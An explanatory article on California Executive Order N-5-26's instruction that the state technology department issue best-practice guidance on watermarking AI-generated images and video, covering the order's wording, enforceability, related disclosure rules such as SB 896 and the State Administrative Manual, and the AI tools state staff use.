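# Watermarking of AI-generated images and video by California state agencies

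## What did California order, and why?

On 30 March 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed Executive Order N-5-26 ("the Order"), which covers how the state buys and uses artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order is an instruction from the governor to the state's own departments, unlike a statute, which the Legislature passes. Most of the Order concerns companies that sell AI to the state, but in its last paragraph Newsom tells the California Department of Technology (CDT), which sets technology policy for the executive branch, to issue guidance on how state agencies should watermark AI-generated or significantly manipulated images and video. A watermark here is a sign in or on a file that shows people or software where the file came from.

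Newsom ordered best-practice guidance on watermarking, though some press reports describe the result as a rule that agencies must watermark. How far such guidance binds an agency is a separate question.

### The five paragraphs

The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* opens with seven recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which a governor sets out background and motives. Five numbered instructions follow:

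1. CDT and the Department of General Services must recommend new certifications in which companies seeking state business would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights.
2. CDT's chief information security officer must review new federal designations of companies as "supply chain risks", and where the officer finds a designation improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from that company.
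3. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) must recommend changes to contractor rules, so that the state does not sign contracts with firms that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.
4. GovOps and several departments must widen the state's own use of generative AI, for instance by giving employees access to vetted tools and by piloting a website that groups public services around life events such as finding a job.
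5. CDT, with GovOps, must issue the watermarking guidance.

Watermarking is a small part of the March Order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which calls the Order "legally modest", focuses mostly on vendors and procurement. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom described the March Order as a measure to protect civil rights and privacy in AI procurement and adoption, and to encourage transparent and responsible use, but did not mention watermarking. There is therefore little official explanation of paragraph 5, and its interpretation depends largely on its wording.

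### Generative AI, provenance and marks

Generative AI (GenAI) produces new text, images, video or audio that resemble the material it learned from. For example, a user can type a description of a flooded highway and get a picture of a flood that never happened. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, which paragraph 5 cites, defines GenAI in much the same way (bill text in CalMatters, 2026).

Provenance is where a file came from and what people or programs have done to it since. For a photograph, that might include the device, the date, a later crop, and the software that replaced a grey sky with a blue one. The Act uses the term "provenance data" for such information when its format is compatible with widely adopted technical specifications. A person or program has to attach a provenance record, which makes it different from a guess made afterwards, by eye or by software, about whether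 a picture looks artificial.

Agencies could attach it by any of three kinds of mark.

- A visible label is wording or a symbol that a viewer can read without help, such as "Image created with AI" across the corner of a picture. The Act's name for a notice that a person can easily perceive is a manifest disclosure.
- Signed metadata travels inside the file, alongside the picture. Metadata is information about data, like the time and camera model that a phone stores with each photo. A digital signature, a cryptographic seal, identifies who vouches for the record, and checking software can tell if anyone has changed the record since. The leading standard is C2PA, and users meet its records under the name Content Credentials.
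- An invisible watermark sits in the pixels or frames themselves. Software alters them too slightly for the eye to notice, in a pattern that matching software can detect.

Signed metadata and invisible watermarks can both serve as what the Act calls a latent disclosure, meaning information in the content that software can read but a viewer would not plainly perceive.

Newsom's text does not define "watermark", and usage varies a good deal. For centuries the word meant a faint emblem in paper or a portrait in a banknote, and later a translucent logo over a photograph, all of them visible. Route Fifty's *AI and the new rules of digital trust* (2026), a commentary for government readers, describes a digital watermark broadly, as a clue "placed in or attached to" AI-generated material, and warns that it may not be visible. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) uses the term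 for embedding information within content to indicate that AI generated it. Ropes & Gray uses it more narrowly, equating "watermarked" with latent disclosures as opposed to visible ones. Under that usage a plain caption would not count as a watermark, and neither would a logo across a photograph, the standard example in everyday speech. Such loose usage is common in policy, and *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between policy discourse and technical capabilities.

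A mark of any kind is evidence only about the origin of an image or video. A health department can illustrate sound medical advice with an AI-generated picture, and a forger can circulate a false picture without any mark. Route Fifty likewise notes that a watermark does not prove that something is false, nor does its absence prove that something is genuine.

### The watermarking paragraph, phrase by phrase

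Paragraph 5 is one sentence of about fifty words, and almost every phrase in it leaves CDT something to decide.

The paragraph requires CDT, in collaboration with GovOps, to issue a document for state agencies. It does not require any agency to watermark anything.

The time limit is "within 120 days". Paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 add "of the issuance of this Order". Paragraph 5 omits those words, but there is no other apparent starting point. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California issued order on artificial intelligence procurement standards* (2026) accordingly gives the deadline as 28 July 2026.

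The guidance is for "departments and agencies", a phrase the order also leaves undefined. In his 2023 AI order, Newsom repeatedly referred to agencies and departments "subject to my authority". The GenAI chapter of California's State Administrative Manual, which contains state policy, similarly refers to departments, agencies, boards and commissions under the governor's direct authority. If CDT writes for that group, the guidance is not addressed to cities, counties, the courts or the Legislature.

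The Order requires agencies to learn how to "appropriately" watermark. That word implies that the right treatment varies from case to case, but the Order contains no test for deciding what is appropriate. CDT could advise a prominent label for a lifelike wildfire scene and a less noticeable one for a cartoon on a recycling leaflet, or it could advise the same treatment for everything.

The Order's phrase "according to industry best practices" refers to whatever technology companies and standards bodies currently do. Newsom names no standard, not even C2PA, so the guidance can change with the technology. However, the Order itself contains no fixed specification that an outsider could use to check an agency's image.

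The guidance must also be "in line with" sections 22757.2 and 22757.3 of the Business and Professions Code, both from the AI Transparency Act. Section 22757.2 concerns a free tool that lets people check whether a particular company's system made or altered a file. Section 22757.3 concerns the disclosures that the system puts into the file. Both place duties on covered providers, meaning the makers of GenAI systems. An agency that only uses somebody else's image generator is not a maker, so CDT has to adapt these rules into advice for agencies that use such systems. The current text of the two sections gives little help with terminology, because it uses the word "disclosure" and never "watermark".

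The order covers material that is "AI-generated or significantly manipulated". Read literally, "AI" modifies only "generated", so the phrase could include a photograph that an employee had heavily altered by hand. The Governor of California's press release of the same day, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, instead refers to "AI-generated images or manipulated video", which omits "significantly" and leaves out manipulated photographs. The signed text takes precedence, but it gives no threshold for "significantly".

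Finally, the paragraph covers "images or video" but not text or audio. It therefore excludes a letter that an employee drafted with a chatbot and a recorded telephone message in a synthetic voice. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the cited Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so the guidance can be narrower than the statute it must match. Newsom gives no reason for omitting either text or audio. There is an obvious technical reason to omit text, since anyone can weaken a hidden signal in a passage by rewording, shortening or translating it. The omission of audio is harder to explain on technical grounds, given that the Legislature was willing to include it.

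### The stated reasons

None of the Order's recitals mentions watermarks, deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings that falsely appear authentic) or misinformation. The nearest they come to a reason for marking images is in a recital that lists benefits of GenAI for government and science, then new risks from careless use or misuse: mass surveillance, "manipulation of information" and breaches of people's civil rights. The closing recital refers to the state's responsibility to make sure that GenAI tools "are deployed transparently". This suggests that paragraph 5 has the simpler purpose of making the state be open about its own use of AI to make pictures.

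The governor's release adds little. It is about procurement and does not mention misinformation, and its only quote from Newsom is about making companies protect people's rights. A single sentence covers watermarking, referring to "recommendations and best practices" and claiming that the measure is the first of its kind nationwide.

The word "misinformation" came from press coverage of the order. *California AI order requires firms seeking state contracts to have safeguards* (Reuters, 2026) reported, "To avoid misinformation, the order requires agencies to watermark" images or videos that AI may have generated. *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (Fredly, 2026), a longer newspaper account, also begins its sentence on watermarking with "To avoid misinformation", but more accurately says that the order instructs CDT to develop best-practice guidance. The two articles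 are probably not independent evidence of the governor's motive, because Fredly's article credits Reuters as a contributor.

The reporters' interpretation is still reasonable, because limiting misinformation is a declared aim of the statute with which the guidance must agree. When the Legislature amended the AI Transparency Act in September 2026, it declared that letting people verify where content came from is "paramount to combating misinformation and disinformation", and gave public health, elections and fraud as examples. But the Legislature declared this six months after the Order, and about a law for AI companies, so the aim should not be attributed to the text that Newsom signed. The Act's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, was also more cautious than the Legislature's findings. His office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) concedes that transparency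 alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud.

Newsom stressed the contrast with Washington. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and on 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered unduly burdensome. The White House proposal would have left states their authority over "state government procurement and use of AI", and Ropes & Gray think that Newsom designed the Order to stay within that exception. Paragraph 5 is consistent with that reading, since it concerns images that the state itself publishes. A more immediate dispute prompted the supply-chain paragraph. Fredly recounts that the Pentagon had designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it declined to remove limits on the use of its model for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge had temporarily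 blocked the designation four days before Newsom signed the Order.

The Order also continued earlier state policy. In *Executive order* N-12-23 of 6 September 2023, Newsom had told departments to study GenAI, run pilot projects, and write guidelines on purchasing, use and training that would address, among other things, "notice of when materials are generated by GenAI". That order's recitals listed disinformation and deception among possible harms, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

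### The dates

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Newsom signs the Order, which takes effect at once |
| 28 July | CDT's watermarking guidance is due |
| 2 August | The AI Transparency Act becomes operative |
| 30 September | SB 1000, a bill amending the Act, becomes law and takes effect at once |

The California Legislature had already postponed the Act's starting date from 1 January to August 2026 through AB 853, published as the *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Senator Becker's office gives the day as 1 August, but the statutory date is 2 August.

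CDT's deadline thus fell five days before companies had to comply with the two sections its guidance was to follow. Nine weeks after the deadline, SB 1000 rewrote both sections and, among other changes, removed covered providers' duty to offer users a visible label. Any guidance that CDT had matched to the July text would therefore need checking against the new text. In his 2023 order, Newsom had told departments to keep considering whether their GenAI guidelines needed revision. Paragraph 5 of the 2026 Order contains no such instruction, and the Order doesn't assign anyone to do the checking.

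## Must agencies watermark, and has the guidance been issued?

The Order does not itself require any agency to watermark images or video. It requires CDT to issue guidance on how to do so. A web and news search on 6 December 2026, more than four months after the deadline, found no copy of the guidance, though CDT may have issued it. Without a copy, it is unclear which marks CDT recommends, how it defines "significantly manipulated", what exceptions it allows, or whether it has revised its advice since SB 1000 changed the underlying statute.

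### The search for the guidance

The California Department of Technology (CDT) posts many of its instructions to agencies on its website, including a numbered list of updates to procedures and standards. In a copy of the list saved on 27 July 2026, no entry mentions watermarking, and the newest is PS-033, dated 30 June, about buying GenAI office tools. This is weak evidence that CDT has not issued the guidance, because the copy was saved a day before the deadline and CDT rarely adds to the list. It added nothing between early October 2025 and the end of June 2026.

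A copy of the California Department of Technology (CDT) site map from 30 July, two days after the deadline, lists no page with watermarking in its title. The latest summaries of changes to the state's two policy manuals date from February 2026, before Newsom signed the Order, so CDT had probably not added the guidance to either manual by 30 July. However, the site map identifies some documents only by number, including SIMM 160, 170 and 180 and Technology Letter 26-01, and one of these could contain the guidance.

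There is less evidence for the period after July. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), a 30 September press release, lists a new law against deleting digital watermarks and the changes to the AI Transparency Act, but does not mention the guidance. Because the release announces bill signings, this omission is only weak evidence that the guidance had not been issued. The December search did not cover the updates and technology letters that CDT issued after July, or the websites of GovOps and the Office of Data and Innovation, another state body that works on GenAI.

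CDT may also have sent the guidance to agencies without posting it. In paragraph 4 of the Order, Newsom told departments to "publish" a toolkit on data minimization (collecting no more personal data than a task needs), and that toolkit was online by 28 July. In paragraph 5 he told CDT only to "issue" guidance "for departments and agencies". An email to each agency's chief information officer would arguably satisfy that wording. The most direct way to find out would be a public records request, for which CDT has a page on its website.

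### The press's "must" and the Order's text

The American Bazaar, a news site, also wrote that agencies "will have to watermark" AI images or videos, and The Decoder's *California sets its own AI rules for state contractors* describes agencies as "required to watermark" them. These and the Reuters report are probably not three independent readings of the Order, because The American Bazaar's opening sentence is the same as Reuters's, and The Decoder's article makes the same points in the same sequence.

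Paragraph 5 does not support them, because its "shall" applies only to CDT. Newsom could have written that departments and agencies "shall watermark" their images. He gave that kind of direct instruction in paragraph 4, which says that GovOps and four named departments "shall" give employees access to vetted AI tools.

An agency that published an unmarked AI picture the day after Newsom signed the Order would not have violated any sentence in it. Still, the reporters' version has some support. Reuters and The American Bazaar both added that agencies would watermark "as per" the guidance, and a governor who commissions instructions for a task presumably expects his departments to carry it out. The word "appropriately" also seems to concern how to watermark rather than whether to.

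Specialist accounts followed the text more closely. Industry Insider's *Newsom Issues New Executive Order on Generative AI*, a trade report on state technology, correctly describes CDT and GovOps as issuing best-practice guidance. The law firm Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) interprets the paragraph the same way. If these accounts are right, an agency's duty to follow the guidance would have to come from another source.

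### Who could enforce the Order

Newsom's Order ends with a clause that stops anyone from using it as grounds to sue the state or its employees. The clause rules out both "substantive" and "procedural" rights, whether enforced "at law or in equity". A substantive right might be a resident's right to see a label on the state's AI images, and a procedural one might be a right to have CDT meet its deadline. "At law or in equity" refers to the remedies a court can give, chiefly money and orders to do something or stop doing it. A resident misled by an unmarked picture therefore couldn't sue under the Order, and a campaign group couldn't use it to have a judge compel CDT to publish the guidance.

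The clause is standard. Newsom used identical wording in Executive Order N-9-26 of September 2026, on the safety of the most advanced AI models, so the clause is not evidence of how seriously he took watermarking. It is also limited to rights arising from the Order, so it would not stop someone from suing over an agency's image under a statute that allows such suits.

CDT still has an instruction from the governor, who heads the executive branch and can hold the department to it. But the Order doesn't penalize delay or require progress reports. Paragraphs 1 and 3 require departments to submit their recommendations to the governor, while paragraph 5 doesn't require CDT to send him a copy of the guidance.

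Even without a penalty, the guidance would put less direct pressure on the agencies that receive it. When the state published its first GenAI purchasing guidelines in 2024, StateScoop's *'Tools, not rules'* quoted an official as saying that "the departments themselves are responsible for whatever risk or unintended consequences" might follow. If CDT had advised a visible label for lifelike pictures, and a department published an unmarked one of a flood that some residents took for real, legislators and reporters would ask why the department ignored the advice.

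The California Department of Technology (CDT) also has some practical leverage, because agencies need its cooperation for other AI work. Its *Summary of Changes to the State Administrative Manual (SAM)* lists a requirement that agencies host every GenAI proof of concept (a small trial of an idea) in a CDT "sandbox" (a closed test environment). An agency that wants help with such a trial has a reason to follow CDT's advice on smaller matters. This leverage is probably weakest for the uses where watermarking matters most. For example, a press officer who makes one picture with an office tool the state has already approved may never need to ask CDT for anything.

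### How guidance becomes binding policy

CDT could turn its advice into an obligation without another order from the governor. *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025), a CDT notice to agencies' technology and security officers, describes the department as responsible for setting California's technology policy. CDT issues that policy through the two manuals, SAM and SIMM. Other documents announce changes to the manuals or help agencies apply them.

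| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-practice guidance | Recommends a course of action | GenAI guidelines of March 2024 |
| SAM section | Sets policy that the bodies it covers must follow | SAM 4986, on GenAI |
| SIMM entry | Supplies the standard, form or method for carrying out a policy | SIMM 5305-F, on assessing GenAI risks |
| Technology letter | Announces new or changed policy | Technology Letter 25-01, on GenAI |
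| Procedures and standards update | Tells technology staff about a new form or process | PS-032, on new risk forms |
| Compliance certification | Has an agency formally declare that it meets a rule | Website accessibility certification |

In SAM, the California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* lists what users "must" or "must not" do. For instance, they must tell their information security officer about any unauthorized disclosure of confidential data through GenAI, and they must not label GenAI content as their own. The second rule is fairly close to a watermarking requirement, but an employee could obey it by publishing an AI picture with no credit.

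SIMM documents often become binding because a SAM section refers to them. For example, SAM 4986.8 requires any agency with an approved GenAI project to follow SIMM 19H, which sets out the stages of such a project. Another SIMM document, CDT's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), supplies a method for judging the risks of a proposed use. CDT could treat watermarking the same way, with a short SAM section requiring agencies to mark AI images and a longer SIMM standard describing the marks.

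That would make the technical part easier to revise, which matters because the Legislature has rewritten the relevant sections since the deadline. CDT already makes such revisions in batches. Industry Insider's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates* describes a single letter that made "minor edits" to two SIMM documents and added language to the state's GenAI toolkit.

Newsom's September 2023 AI order first led to advice and eventually to binding rules. The advice was CDT's *GenAI Guidelines* (2024), issued that March with several other departments. CDT and the Department of General Services said they would update it as agencies tested and used GenAI. CDT followed with a policy letter, *Technology Letter 25-01*, in February 2025. By October, CDT had told agencies that SAM and SIMM now included AI provisions "as directed by" the 2023 order.

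About seventeen months passed between that order and the policy letter. On the same timetable, a binding watermarking policy would come around August 2027, after Newsom's second and final term ends in January 2027. His successor could keep the Order, replace it or stop acting on it.

Technology Letter 25-01 is also an imperfect precedent because CDT relied on a statute as well as the governor's order. That statute was SB 896, the GenAI Accountability Act, which CDT describes as requiring risk assessments and clear communication when the state uses AI in its services. For watermarking, paragraph 5 points to a law about companies that make GenAI systems, so CDT would have to rely mainly on its general power to set technology policy to require marks on every AI image that an agency publishes.

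A department may also need to write a state policy into its own rules before the policy reaches ordinary employees. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*, part of its operations manual, repeats several statewide GenAI rules as things the department "shall ensure". It ties its sandbox rule to the relevant SAM section "or its subsequent iteration", so changes to SAM carry over without a rewrite. A department could adopt CDT's watermarking advice in this way, and its staff would then have to comply even if CDT never made the advice mandatory.

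Someone would also have to check that agencies comply. CDT's site map lists a compliance and enforcement standard for information security, SIMM 5330-H, and the certification for website accessibility, but nothing similar for watermarking. Without such a check, a rule in SAM would still apply, but CDT might not learn that an agency was ignoring it.

### Which public bodies the guidance reaches

The state's existing GenAI policy doesn't settle which "departments and agencies" the Order means, because it uses a wider and a narrower term. The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy Introduction* applies the policy to all "State Entities", along with employees, contractors and other authorized users, unless a chapter provides otherwise. The narrower term, "Executive Branch State Entity" in the State Administrative Manual, covers only bodies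 under the governor's direct authority, as described in Government Code section 11546.1(e).

The mention of contractors matters for images and video because an agency that wants a public health video may hire an advertising firm whose designers use the AI tool. If CDT addresses its guidance only to agencies, it will need to explain how they should pass the advice on to contractors, for instance through a clause in the contract.

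Departments that answer to the governor, such as Corrections and Rehabilitation, are plainly within reach. Several other public bodies are probably outside it:

- Californians elect the attorney general, the controller, the treasurer and the secretary of state separately from the governor, who cannot direct them as he directs his own departments. Secretary of State Shirley Weber attested Newsom's signature on the Order, but that does not place her office under it. The gap is an awkward one, since her office runs the state's elections and a false or doubtful picture could do real harm there.
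- The courts and the Legislature are separate branches of government.
- The University of California and the California State University have their own governing boards, and the university's independence comes from the state constitution.
- Cities, counties and school districts answer to their own elected councils and boards.

Boards and commissions within the executive branch are harder to classify, because some have members who serve fixed terms and make decisions independently of the governor. CDT could avoid disputes about them by listing the bodies it means to include.

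Any of these bodies may adopt the guidance voluntarily. State purchasing could also extend the guidance's reach. CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Procurement Process* explains that local governments may buy GenAI office tools through contracts the state has already negotiated. Buyers who do so must follow SAM and SIMM for that procurement. If CDT required in those manuals that image generators attach signed metadata, a city using the contracts might have to buy a tool that does so. Best-practice guidance outside the manuals would not create that requirement.

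The state would probably need a statute to bind the remaining bodies, and it has used statutes for similar purposes. The September laws the Governor of California announced include one requiring public colleges and universities to create AI training and another on AI bots in public comments at local government meetings.

### "The first of its kind nationwide"

The Governor of California called the watermarking measure "the first of its kind nationwide" in the release that accompanied the Order. The release compares California with other states on AI funding and jobs but not on watermarking, so his office's statement is the only support for the claim.

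Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as the same kind. It is wrong if it means that California was the first state to make its agencies watermark AI images, because the Order's text imposes no such duty. But it could well be right that no other governor had commissioned a guide devoted to watermarking a state's own images and video. A general AI policy in another state that told employees to label AI pictures would be a difficult case, because it might achieve the same result without using the word "watermark".

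The law firm DLA Piper's *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the governor's claim, since it describes the watermarking guidance as in line with a growing number of jurisdictions. It does not refute the claim, because a jurisdiction can require AI companies to mark what their systems produce and still have no rule for the images its own departments publish.

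Newsom's office also uses such phrases freely. The same release calls the whole Order "first-of-its-kind" and an online consultation platform "first-in-the-nation", a phrase Newsom used three times in the recitals of his September order. CDT also had yet to write the guide when the office made the claim. If another state has issued a comparable guide since March, California might have been first only in ordering one.

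## What must agencies already disclose about their use of AI?

State agencies already have to disclose some uses of GenAI, whether or not CDT has issued its watermarking guidance. A 2024 statute, SB 896, requires a disclaimer when an agency uses GenAI to communicate directly with someone about government services and benefits. A section of the State Administrative Manual (SAM) seems to go further. Read literally, it requires a disclosure on all content that GenAI created or substantially altered, which would include images. At least one department has adopted a narrower version of that rule.

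### SB 896

The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), or SB 896, added section 11549.66 to the Government Code. It applies when a state agency or department uses GenAI "to directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits". The agency must then tell the person that GenAI generated the communication. The medium determines where the disclaimer goes:

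| Medium | Required disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominent, at the start of each message |
| Chatbots and other continuous online exchanges | Prominent, throughout the exchange |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and end |
| Video | Prominent, throughout |

The agency must also explain how to contact a human employee. A link to a web page with that information is enough.

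Section 11549.66 has no exceptions, even for emergencies or for text that an employee checked before sending. It also sets no penalty and assigns no one to check compliance. Counsel Stack's *California § 11549.66* (2026) shows no amendment since 2024.

The section is less clear about when the duty applies, because the Legislature did not define "directly communicate". "Person" means a natural person, so a letter to a company falls outside the section. Newsom introduced a public AI tool called AskCA in September 2026 (Governor of California, *Government, made easier*, 2026). If AskCA answers a resident's question about a benefit, the duty clearly applies, and the disclaimer has to stay on the screen throughout. It is harder to say whether the duty covers a letter that an employee drafts with a chatbot, edits and signs, because GenAI wrote some of the words but a person sent the message.

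It is also unclear whether agencies must disclose their use of AI in announcements to the general public. In 2026 Assemblymember Tri Ta proposed extending SB 896 to these announcements through AB 2412. In *AB 2412* (2026), an analysis for the Assembly's appropriations committee, Zohar wrote that current law did not require disclosure in social media posts, press releases or public health messaging. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 2412* (2026) instead describes SB 896 as already covering communication "with the public", and AB 2412 as a clarification. Zohar's reading fits the statute better, since a press release is not a direct communication with "a person".

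Legislators also changed their minds about whether the bill should cover AI-assisted drafting. In April the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2412* (2026) described the bill as covering all public-facing media that used GenAI "in the drafting". By June Ta had amended it to exclude the use of GenAI "to assist in the drafting of a communication". The Assembly had passed the bill by 73 votes to 0, but Ta had the final Senate committee hearing canceled on 26 June. CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026) records the cancellation and lists no later action. SB 896 therefore still has its original wording and both uncertainties.

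### The wider rule in the State Administrative Manual

Section 4986 of the State Administrative Manual, the chapter on generative AI (GenAI), became binding policy in February 2025. Section 4986.10 requires "a specified disclosure" on "[a]ll content created or substantially altered by GenAI." A separate item addresses communications covered by SB 896. Its sample disclaimer has a blank for the medium, with "image" as the first option, and refers to content generated "in whole or in part" with AI.

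Taken literally, the first item already requires agencies to disclose AI images, including those on posters and social media. The second item supports this reading, because it would largely repeat the first if the first covered only messages about government services.

There are also reasons to read the rule narrowly. The sentence that introduces it covers GenAI that "involves state data, or provides public service" and requires agencies to notify consumers "that they are interacting with GenAI". Someone who walks past a poster is not interacting with GenAI in the ordinary sense. The rule is also in a section on privacy. The California Department of Technology's *Information Technology (IT) Policies for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025), the letter that announced the chapter, summarizes that section as a duty to protect data privacy and security and does not mention labels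 on content.

The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because "all content" is hard to limit to chatbots and letters. If it is right, press reports that agencies "must" mark AI images were closer to the truth than the Order's text suggests, but the duty would come from SAM, a reason the reports did not give. An agency could meet that duty with a plain caption and no hidden watermark. CDT could settle the question in its watermarking guidance by explaining how the SAM requirement and the Order fit together.

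Section 4986.10 also probably covers more bodies than the Order does. It applies to every "State Entity", which SAM defines to include colleges and universities and the offices of separately elected officials. As written, it therefore covers the secretary of state's office.

Two other disclosure duties in SAM concern AI systems more than the content they produce. Agencies must let people opt out of communicating with GenAI and speak to a real person. A state body that has built or substantially modified a GenAI system since 2022 and offers it to Californians must publish a summary of the system's training data and update the summary every year.

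### What staff may make

The acceptable-use rules in section 4986.12 cover only the bodies under the governor's direct authority. The California Department of General Services publishes the current version, from February 2026. The rules prohibit using GenAI for "spoofs or fraud, including deepfake, impersonation, misinformation, phishing, or social engineering to harm individuals".

The last three words make the ban ambiguous. The rule bans every deepfake if those words apply only to social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), but only harmful deepfakes if they apply to the whole list. For example, a department director might agree to let an AI copy of her read an announcement in Vietnamese in a clearly labeled video. The stricter reading might forbid that video, while the looser one would allow it. A ban on all deepfakes would leave little need for watermarking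 guidance on videos of real people.

Staff must also check GenAI output before using it and use only accounts and equipment that the state has provided or approved. The rule against labeling GenAI content as one's own doesn't require staff to credit the AI, so they must consult section 4986.10 to see whether a picture needs a caption.

### The risk assessment

Before an agency adopts a GenAI tool, its chief information officer normally has to assess the risk using form SIMM 5305-F. The California Department of Technology requires the form for purchases, renewals and systems built in-house, with some exemptions. It also requires the form for free tools if staff enter state data into them. An employee who asks a free image generator for "a cyclist on a wet road" enters no state data, so the form would not apply, but the rule about approved accounts still would.

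The form rates each tool as low, moderate or high risk on the data it handles, what the agency uses it for, and the damage a security breach could do. The highest of the three ratings becomes the overall rating, so a tool that handles confidential data is high-risk. The low-risk examples include grammar checkers and "content creation tools for image, video, ads, and marketing".

That makes sense for information security, but it doesn't measure how easily the output could mislead the public. A generator that makes lifelike pictures of car crashes can get the same rating as a grammar checker, and CDT generally looks less closely at low-risk tools. An agency could follow the whole procedure without anyone asking whether its pictures need a mark.

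SAM requires information technology and telecommunications contracts to include a clause requiring contractors to disclose certain uses of GenAI. An advertising firm's contract for a poster campaign would not normally fall into either category, so the department would have to add its own clause to learn whether the firm's pictures came from AI.

### One department's version

The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's operations manual repeats many of these rules and applies them to all personnel. They may use GenAI only for official purposes, and the department's chief information officer must approve every use. The department must offer people who use a service involving GenAI an alternative without it "where appropriate", and must give those who contest a GenAI-assisted outcome access to human review.

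The department's disclosure rule has almost the same wording as the one in SAM, but it applies only when the department uses the content "to directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits", the same condition as in SB 896. The rule is a little wider than SB 896 because it covers content that GenAI substantially altered as well as content it created, but it is narrower than a literal reading of SAM. For example, the department's manual would not require disclosure for an AI picture on a recruitment poster, though SAM might.

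This shows that the people who had to apply the rule did not take it to mean every image. It doesn't prove that the narrow reading is correct, because a department cannot reduce its duties under state policy by rewriting them. Copied rules can also fall out of date. The department's manual still prohibits staff from entering confidential data into "commercially available" GenAI, while CDT has since changed the statewide rule to refer to systems that the organization has not approved. The same could happen if departments copy the watermarking guidance into their manuals.

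### The tools staff use

The California Department of Technology (CDT) built Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. CDT's *Poppy* (2026) announced the assistant's move from a pilot with more than 2,700 employees to statewide availability on 1 July 2026. Staff can choose from ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, according to CDT's *Poppy* page on the state's GenAI website. Departments can pay $8 per user a month and do not need to complete SIMM 5305-F.

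Poppy is mainly for text, data and code. The California Department of Technology's service page, *Meet Poppy*, lists uses such as drafting, summarizing and writing software, but not making images. This could vary by department, because since September 2026 departments have been able to request a separate version and choose its models and features (California Department of Technology, *Poppy Dedicated Environments Now Available*, 2026).

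Staff are more likely to make images with commercial products. The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) lists ways to buy ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. It also lists GenAI products from the design software maker Adobe, which are available through the state's software licensing program. The state has since negotiated discounts. A June agreement gives agencies Claude at half price, according to Maxwell (2026) in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*. A deal announced on 4 December offers them ChatGPT Enterprise with no per-user fee and half-price usage, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*.

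The California Department of Technology (CDT) will not necessarily know which agencies use AI tools to make images. The shared contracts for office tools cover "content creation", and agencies under the governor must assess the risk before they buy. But under CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, agencies keep the risk assessment form for a low-risk use and do not send it to CDT.

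Some of these tools should mark images automatically. The AI Transparency Act requires a latent disclosure, or hidden mark, in images and video from GenAI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have what Morgan Lewis called "a significant user base". An agency that uses a large company's public image generator can therefore expect the file to contain one. Images from Poppy are less certain to have a mark because Poppy is closed to the public, even though it runs large companies' models. CDT's notice about the shared contracts does not make marking a condition of purchase, though the individual contracts might.

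A hidden watermark would not satisfy SB 896, because the person receiving the message would not see it and it would not tell them how to reach a human employee.

### SB 896 and the watermarking paragraph compared

SB 896 and paragraph 5 of the Order overlap mainly on video:

| | SB 896 | Watermarking paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Writing, chat, audio and video | Images and video |
| Trigger | An agency uses GenAI to communicate directly about services or benefits | An image or video is AI-generated or significantly manipulated |
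| Audience | An individual | Anyone; the paragraph names no audience |
| What the viewer gets | A disclaimer and a way to reach a human | Whatever marks CDT recommends |
| Force | Statute, binding on agencies | An order to CDT to write guidance |

SB 896's placement rules do not mention still images, even though its definition of GenAI includes systems that make them. If an employee writes a benefits letter and adds an AI-generated picture, GenAI arguably did not generate "the communication". The watermarking paragraph covers that picture, but not a letter written entirely by AI.

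The governor also cannot waive SB 896, because it is a statute.

Suppose a department emails a video to each person whose food assistance is due for renewal, and an AI-generated presenter explains which documents to send. SB 896 applies because the department is using GenAI to address individuals about a benefit. The department must display a prominent disclaimer throughout the video and include contact details for a human employee or a link to those details. The video is also within the subject of the watermarking guidance, so CDT might advise adding a mark that software can read.

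If the department then posts the same video on its public YouTube channel, it is probably making a general announcement, which SB 896 does not cover, according to Zohar. The department would still be wise to keep the disclaimer, because removing it would mean maintaining two versions and SAM may require a disclosure on both.

Suppose a transportation department generates a lifelike picture of a wrecked car on a wet highway for a road-safety poster, and an employee adds the slogan "Slow down in the rain". The department prints the poster for rest stops and posts it online. SB 896 does not apply, because the poster addresses no particular person and offers no service or benefit. The watermarking paragraph covers the picture because it is AI-generated, but it only calls for CDT to advise the department. Any existing duty to label the poster would have to come from section 4986.10. Under the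 literal reading, the department needs a line such as "This image was generated using artificial intelligence", but under the version in the Corrections manual it could print the poster without one.

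## What does the statute behind the guidance require?

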